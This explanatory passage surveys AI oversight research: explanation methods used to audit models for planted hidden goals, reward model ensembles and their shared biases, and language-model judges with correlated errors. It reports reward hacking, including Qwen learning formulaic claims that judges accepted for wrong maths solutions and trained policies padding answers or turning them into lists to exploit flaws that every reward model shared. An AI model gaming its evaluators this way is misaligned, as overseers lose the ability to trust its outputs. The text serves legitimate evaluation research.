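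In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and gave the correct result, 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces how parts of the model influence its output, supported this.

When explanations are used in this way, a high rate of false claims mostly wastes time, because a wrong hypothesis fails the later check. It matters more that the explanations sometimes suggest a correct hypothesis nobody would otherwise have thought of. The language case and the auditing exercise are evidence that they do, and the critics' experiments on models with up to 12 billion parameters don't contradict this. Larger models may also write more useful explanations. Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three Claude models but did best on four of the five known-answer tests, although differences between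 the models make this comparison uncertain.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to check hypotheses is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers could search the training data for an explanation of the Russian answers. But if an explanation suggests that a model has a hidden goal, there may be no independent record to compare it with. In the auditing exercise, such a record existed only because researchers had planted the motive. Finding no suspicious theme is also only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, since verbalizers can omit information that a probe finds.

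A fluent explanation may also persuade people who don't make the check. Dingeto found that adding a carefully chosen false claim to an explanation can leave the reconstruction score almost as high, so the score should not be used as a measure of truth.

Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep certain facts easy for a probe to read. The probe can then check claims about those facts without relying on the reconstructor. On the made-up stories, this training made the explanations of the chosen details almost entirely true and eliminated the codes. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the share of true words rose from 6% to 44%, and the probe was a more reliable source than the explanation. But the method works only for facts that developers chose and could label during training, so it can't check claims about a motive that nobody knew to look for.

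## Ensembles of reward models

A reconstructor trained separately from a verbalizer can expose a private code that the original pair shares. Developers use a similar idea to guard against mistakes in a reward model, which predicts what people prefer and provides the reward in training. They train several, called an ensemble, and hope that when one overrates a bad output, the others will not. This protects against overoptimisation only to the extent that the members make different mistakes.

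### Combining the scores

Suppose four reward models score two answers to the same question, and the first model greatly overrates answer A. The table shows four ways to combine the scores.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9, 4, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.5 |
| Median | 4 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.25 | 4.375 |

The variance is the average squared difference between a score and the mean, so the last rule penalises disagreement. A developer has to choose the size of the penalty, here 0.5. Only the mean favours A, because a single very high score is enough to raise it. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates the answer, but it rejects good answers that one member underrates.

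None of these rules helps if all the models make the same mistake. If all four overrate lists by three points, rewriting B as a list raises its scores to 7, 8, 7 and 8. The mean, median and minimum each rise by three points, and so does the penalised score, because the models disagree by the same amount as before.

The rules also require scores on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from the difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt, so adding ten points to both doesn't affect training. The minimum could then just reflect which model happens to give low scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty in training that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

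### A large model in place of people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the outputs really are. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a design from earlier work in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement:

1. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one.
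2. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the choices at random, because human raters often disagree at least that much.
3. They trained five much smaller reward models on these choices. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.
4. They optimised answers against the ensemble and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

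One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when some choices were reversed. With reversed choices, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not.

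Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Caution helped because training on the mean alone evidently produced answers that some members overrated and others didn't. With reversed choices, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean, but only by about 20% when it also penalised variance. Four or five members were enough to get most of the benefit.

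However, the errors that Coste and colleagues introduced were random, so they didn't favour any particular kind of answer. Human raters may share a preference, for example for long answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn it.

### Different seeds before and after pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text they saw. They then trained each version as a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

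The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when choosing the best of many outputs. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 26% if they did not.

Models that shared their pretraining also overrated the same outputs. The model that chose the summary gave it an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Rescoring the summary with a model that had the same pretraining would therefore have made the choice look better than rescoring it with a more independent model.

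Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. The table gives the results for the largest reward models, with the scores in each ensemble averaged. The win rate is how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen output higher than an output from the original language model.

| Task | Single reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
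|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant's replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The evaluator was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it might have made the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2 as an evaluator, since it was not trained on those preferences. Ensembles again did better than single models, but PaLM 2 detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first evaluator had.

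Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that cautious rules had little advantage over the mean. On the Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and different pretraining, the minimum won 88.3% of the time and the mean won 90.0%. The cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models, perhaps because those models' scores varied more. This may explain why the two studies differ, since Coste and colleagues mostly used even smaller reward models and trained some of them on noisy data.

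### Flaws that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways reinforcement learning had changed the outputs. They found five changes that raised scores without improving the outputs, and using an ensemble prevented none of them.

Lists became much more common in the assistant's replies after training. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. They made up about 50% of the assistant's replies after training with the ensemble or with any one of three of the five individual reward models.

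When the researchers trained with the ensemble, the Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training increased both far beyond anything in the preference data.

For news summaries, the reward was a score for factual consistency with the article. The summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that makes few specific claims has few chances to be wrong, so every reward model gave vaguer summaries higher scores. Ensembles helped little on this task, and pretraining their members differently made almost no difference.

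Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty about outputs far from the training data. If raters preferred a 40-word summary to a 30-word one, every member may learn that longer is better. The members would then all give a 100-word summary a higher score, even though no rater compared summaries that long.

### Convergence to a biased policy

A theorem published in 2026 explains why adding members doesn't remove such flaws. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider training that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

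(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the reward is the mean score of n reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. As n grows, the trained policy approaches the one that training on the procedure's average score would give. The upper bound on the expected gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models roughly halves it. If the models' errors average out to zero for every answer, the trained policy approaches the best one possible with that penalty, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best according to the biased score.

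For example, suppose the original model is equally likely to give a concise answer worth two points and a padded answer worth one. With a penalty strength of 1, training on these true values would make the concise answer 73% likely. But if reward models gave the padded answer three points on average, training on a very large ensemble of them would make the padded answer 73% likely. A single reward model might happen not to overrate padding and so favour the concise answer, but the large ensemble would reliably favour the padded one.

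Weakening the penalty makes the bias more harmful. The padded answer becomes 88% likely at a strength of 0.5 and 98% likely at 0.25. The formula multiplies an answer's probability by e^(error/β), where β is the penalty's strength, so a two-point error contributes a factor of about 7 at a strength of 1 and about 3,000 at 0.25.

The theorem describes the ideal result of training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to this ideal, but the reinforcement learning methods they tested fell well short of it. They ran no new experiments with ensembles. Their guarantee can also be very loose when the penalty is weak, because the constant multiplying 1/√n can grow exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

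### What disagreement measures

An evaluator might hope to find the remaining errors by looking for outputs on which the members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can't work for shared errors. In a simple version of their analysis, each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has J members, then

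variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared part does not appear in the second equation at all. The table compares two ensembles of four.

| | Ensemble 1 | Ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each member's own part | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 1.1 | 0.6 |

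The second ensemble's members disagree five times as much, but their mean is more accurate. An evaluator who preferred the ensemble with more agreement would choose the worse one.

Better analysis of the scores would not solve this problem without further assumptions. If four models all give a list seven points, the list may be worth seven, or it may be worth four and all the models overrated it by three. The scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs information from outside the ensemble.

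A single stronger model gives an imperfect estimate of the errors that ensemble members share, because its own errors look like shared errors of the ensemble. If it underrates an answer, for example, all the members will appear to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing the ensemble with two references corrects the estimate, provided the references' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Such references may be hard to find. The scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

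### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

Rare errors can determine the outcome when a system searches for the highest score. Suppose each of four reward models overrates a random 1% of answers by three points, independently of the others. Another 0.1% of answers contain a flaw that makes all four overrate them by three points. Among 10,000 answers of otherwise similar quality, about 400 are overrated by just one model, which raises each answer's mean score by only 0.75 points. About ten are overrated by all four, which raises the mean by the full three points. Best-of-n sampling will therefore almost certainly pick one of those ten, although a person who checked 100 random answers would probably not see the flaw.

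Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without generating thousands of answers at once, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement gives even less credit to answers that only one model overrates, but neither method penalises the ten answers that all four models overrate.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much damage search can do. If v is the variance of the mean's error and K the number of answers, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

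√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This is 2.4 standard deviations of the error for 16 answers, 3.3 for 256 and 4.3 for 12,500. The limit grows slowly, but it never stops growing. It also assumes that very large errors are rare, as in a normal distribution. A flaw that earns an enormous score could do more damage.

If the errors are normally distributed, adding any number of similar members to the first ensemble in the table lowers this limit by at most 5%, because the members share nearly all their error. Adding similar members to the second ensemble could lower the limit by almost 60%.

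Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models from several families on the outputs of two small language models. An ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, by the formula for correlated sources. It scored its chosen answers more realistically than a single reward model did, but the answers were not much better. When choosing from 32 answers, it overstated the chosen answer's quality by 33% to 46% less, and that answer's shortfall in quality from the best available one was only 10% to 16% smaller.

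A further test used grade-school maths problems, with 32 candidate solutions for each. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a correct one for 10% of the problems. For another 27%, at least one solution was correct, but the ensemble chose a wrong one. The minimum, the penalty for disagreement and more elaborate weightings did not reliably do better than the mean. The small model that wrote the solutions got 3% of them right, so the methods may compare differently with a stronger model.

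### Where diversity helps

Using different pretrained models gives an ensemble some real diversity. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In one comparison, the same developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

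Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama using the same data and settings. The difference between the two narrowed with more data and had mostly disappeared by about 100,000 comparisons, though models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. More preference data therefore makes reward models agree more. This helps if the raters were right, but it also passes any bias they had to all the models. Combining a model that favours love with one that favours freedom produces a compromise that may not match what people prefer.

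Another option is to train each member on different comparisons, but Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because training on less made reward models worse. Separate samples would reduce errors caused by the choice of examples, but not a preference for long answers that appears in every sample. Reducing that kind of error would require raters or instructions with different biases.

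Making the members differ from an earlier stage of training also takes more compute, since an ensemble with different pretraining needs several pretrained models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs much less compute, in which the members share one network and differ only in their last layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made by LoRA fine-tuning gave better protection than ones with separate last layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles gave better protection when their members had less in common.

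Even models from different families can share a weakness that training will exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths without an answer key. The reward came from language models estimating the probability that a solution was correct. When Qwen judged its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but it collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising.

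The researchers then averaged the judgements of Qwen and three models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. Qwen had found formulaic ways of writing that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. When Qwen was the only judge, these included claiming that the answer was the only logical conclusion and repeating it many times.

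Adding information from outside the models worked better than adding judges. Rentschler and Roberts went back to Qwen as the only judge but included the correct answer in its prompt for 1% of the problems. This prevented the collapse, though accuracy fell slightly late in training.

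## Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can give an ordinary language model the output and instructions for grading it. Many evaluators use these model judges because they are faster and cheaper than people. But a judge can be wrong too, and evaluators usually justify relying on it by showing that it agrees with human raters or other judges.

A judge's prompt usually takes one of two forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and then output A, B, or C for a tie. In rubric grading, the judge reads a single answer and decides whether it meets each item on a list. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in finance and law, an answer earns four points on one item if it offers a backup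 option in case secured funding shrinks.

Some prompts also give the judge the correct answer to the question, called a reference answer. Without it, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, and any errors there can affect the verdict.

### Agreement with human raters

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early test in which strong judges agreed with human raters' preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Such a judge's accuracy depends on how often the raters were right, both when it agreed with them and when it didn't. Suppose each task has two possible verdicts, the raters choose the correct one 80% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If the judge disagrees only when the raters are wrong, it is always right. If it disagrees only when they are right, it repeats all their mistakes and is right 60% of the time.

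Model judges and human raters may well share mistakes, since a fluent answer can impress both. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes models taking the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 scored 37 points out of 100 on the written judgment, but the examiners worried that its professional appearance would convince people without expertise. If such people had rated it, a model judge with the same weakness would have agreed with them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings also inherit the raters' biases.

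### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high even if the judge has no ability to tell good answers from bad. *VADE* (2026), a set of finance and law tasks, compares a judge's verdicts on 632 rubric items with those of two professional reviewers:

| | Reviewer passed | Reviewer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 573 | 13 |
| Judge failed | 8 | 38 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 611 items, or 96.7%. But the reviewers passed 581 items, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed with them 91.9% of the time.

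Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The judge passed 92.7% of the items and the reviewers passed 91.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an item with probability 0.927 × 0.919 = 0.852 and both would fail it with probability 0.073 × 0.081 = 0.006. The expected agreement is 0.858, so kappa is (0.967 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858), or about 0.77. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so this judge is good, though not as good as 96.7% agreement sounds. The judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

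Kappa can drop sharply when nearly all the verdicts are the same, which *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives as a reason for leaving it out. If two graders each fail a different one of 50 answers, they agree on 96% of the answers, but their kappa is slightly below 0. A table of verdicts like the one above avoids this problem because readers can see how many failures the comparison is based on.

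Kappa also does nothing about shared mistakes. A judge that copied every error of its human raters would have a kappa of 1.

### Judges that track correct verdicts

The best judges do well even when the standard is correctness instead of preference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, while JudgeBench contains items labelled for objective correctness, including mathematics and coding. The table shows four of the judges.

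| Judge | Kappa with human preferences | Kappa with correct verdicts | Raw agreement with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 64.5% |

GPT-4o agrees with human preferences nearly as well as GPT-5.4 does, but its kappa is only about half as high on items with a correct verdict. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which uses correct verdicts. Checking the judges only against human preferences would therefore have missed most of the difference between them. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off, which may have affected the scores.

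Where no objective answer exists, evaluators can compare how well a judge agrees with experts to how well the experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did this with five experts who graded models' attempts to find scientific laws. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined verdict, and pairs of experts had kappas between 0.82 and 0.91.

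In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge the safety of 64 language model replies to simulated users with psychosis. Two people graded the replies on seven criteria developed with clinicians, such as whether the reply validated the user's delusion. Their kappa was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the agreed grades, and two other judges had 0.68 and 0.56.

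These results suggest that a good judge can replace one of the human graders. They don't show that the graders were right, since experts who learned the same standards can share the same mistakes.

### Judges that agree with themselves

A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in Qwen 3 8B, whose repeated verdicts had a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, its choices between the two positions differed from an even split by 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's choices differed by 0.4 points.

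Swapping the order of the answers exposes a judge's position bias without ground truth. Telling the judge to ignore the order does not reliably remove the bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a prompt with this instruction, and all nine judges still showed some preference for the first answer.

Swapping cannot reveal that a judge is wrong about the subject. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer agreed with finance experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) cites this finding and measures how often a model's wrong answers are consistent. Despite its title, the paper tested models on answering questions rather than on judging other models' answers, but a judge that has to work out the answer itself can make the same mistakes.

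One study used four sets of financial questions, three of them multiple-choice and taken from professional exams. It altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each alteration. GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and the altered versions. If the answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, a typical filter would certify the original answer as reliable.

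Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were in the certified group. In 78% of these certified errors, all three altered versions led to the same wrong answer. The share of errors that the filter certified depended on the type of question:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Share certified as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 1 | 515 | 48% |
| Chartered Financial Analyst, level 2 | 542 | 58% |
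| Chartered Market Technician | 630 | 60% |
| Calculations from financial tables (FinQA) | 327 | 83% |

The high figure for calculations is surprising, because wrong free-form answers should seldom match by chance. Presumably a model that picks the wrong number from a table picks the same one every time. No single type of alteration accounted for most of the certified errors, so dropping any one type would not have fixed the filter.

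The 60% also reflects the size of the certified group, which contained 90% of all answers. Certified answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and the others 33.7% of the time. Filtering therefore reduced the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors still passed the filter.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of certified errors hardly changes as the threshold rises, and conclude that these errors are not borderline cases. But the scale partly explains this stability. With four multiple-choice answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and full agreement scores 1, with no possible score in between, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four answers to match.

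### Models that approve their own work

Many automated systems have a model write something and then check it. The check works only if the model applies the same standard both times. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether ten models do so. Two of its tests need no answer key. In one, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers its own question. In the other, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid.

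They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated known medical mistakes. These came from a collection of language model errors that clinicians had confirmed, such as broadly correct advice that omits the signs that a patient should go to hospital. The researchers matched the two measures by concept, such as triage, and controlled for the models' accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions.

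Models that agreed more with their own evaluations repeated more of the mistakes. In the main estimate, going from chance-level to perfect consistency corresponded to roughly three times the odds of repeating a mistake. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036) after adjustment for dependence between measurements from the same model.

The pattern holds only in comparisons between models, and the study included just ten. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The result also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then has to evaluate it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may simply tend to say yes, which would raise their apparent consistency without any stable grasp of the concepts. The study is weak evidence that consistency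 causes mistakes, but a good reason not to choose a self-checking model by its consistency alone.

### Judges that resemble the models they grade

Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

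Two models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

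To see how shared errors distort grades, they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose this judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and that, when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and the judge are right | 45 | 75 |
| Both are wrong with the same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Score according to the judge | 54 | 78 |
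| True score | 50 | 90 |

The judge overrates the weaker model because it accepts the mistakes they share, and it underrates the stronger model because it rejects correct answers to questions the judge itself got wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects in the real data. They also found that judges often inflated the scores of models from their own company the most.

Prompted judges show a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong without a reference answer. They measured each judge's similarity to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. It also counts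 two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but resemblance and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

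These judges date from 2024, and the study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. But Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, replacing an old judge with a better one may lead to fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder for other models to notice.

### How many votes a panel contains

Evaluators often combine several judges by majority vote. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

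The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for correlated sources, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. On three other sets of questions, the figure was between 2.0 and 2.5. Ten human annotators were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones on the original set.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

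Some of the errors may come from ambiguous sentences, for which the majority label is only the more common reading. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46, which is consistent with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers more alike.

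Choosing judges from different families helped only a little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

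*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a family provided more new information than adding a prompt. Together, the 21 combinations gave about as much information as 2.6 independent judges.

The two studies also differ on whether a panel is worth using. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best judge did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on the other three, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But an evaluator needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, so a panel may be the safer choice without them. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, as was also the case when polling models for answers and when using ensembles of reward models.

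Another remedy is to replace one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, did this for code by running tests. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on items where the panel had split by a single vote and did not change on the others, because replacing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. If all nine judges approve faulty code, a failed test that replaces one of their votes will be outvoted eight to one.

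### Reference answers

Giving the judge the correct answer makes its task much easier, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on difficult competition mathematics, where a program can verify the answers. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. Qwen3 1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with them.

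A judge may still ignore a reference answer that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, the drop nearly disappeared.

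An evaluator would not normally supply a wrong reference, but the same thing could happen when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. Some models are much less prone to this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in the main tests. Reasoning also seems to help. One Qwen3 model lost 49 points on the science questions, while a version that reasons before answering lost only 14.

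A judge that uses reference answers still depends on ground truth, and replaces only the person who would otherwise compare each answer with the reference. This is useful for questions with one correct answer, but an essay or a piece of advice may have many good versions that look nothing like the reference.

### Expert labels on a sample

When experts cannot label everything, they can label a sample and use it to measure the judge's error rates. Let t be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the judge passes a share q of a model's answers, the share that is really correct is

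(q − f) / (t − f).

If a judge passes 95% of correct answers, 20% of wrong ones and 65% of a new model's answers, the new model's true accuracy is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate method that also builds these error rates into the estimate.

The correction is accurate only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new model. If the new model resembles the judge, the judge may pass 40% of its wrong answers instead of 20%, and the same 65% would then mean a true accuracy of only 45%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

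The sample should also contain the kind of answers the judge will grade. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, compared GPT-5.4-mini as a judge with a human expert. The model met a statistical standard for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people, but not on solutions written by language models.

Using a judge reduces the number of expert labels an evaluator needs. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce that number by more than half. The limit does not apply when a strong judge grades a weaker model, but a newly released model may be better than every available judge.
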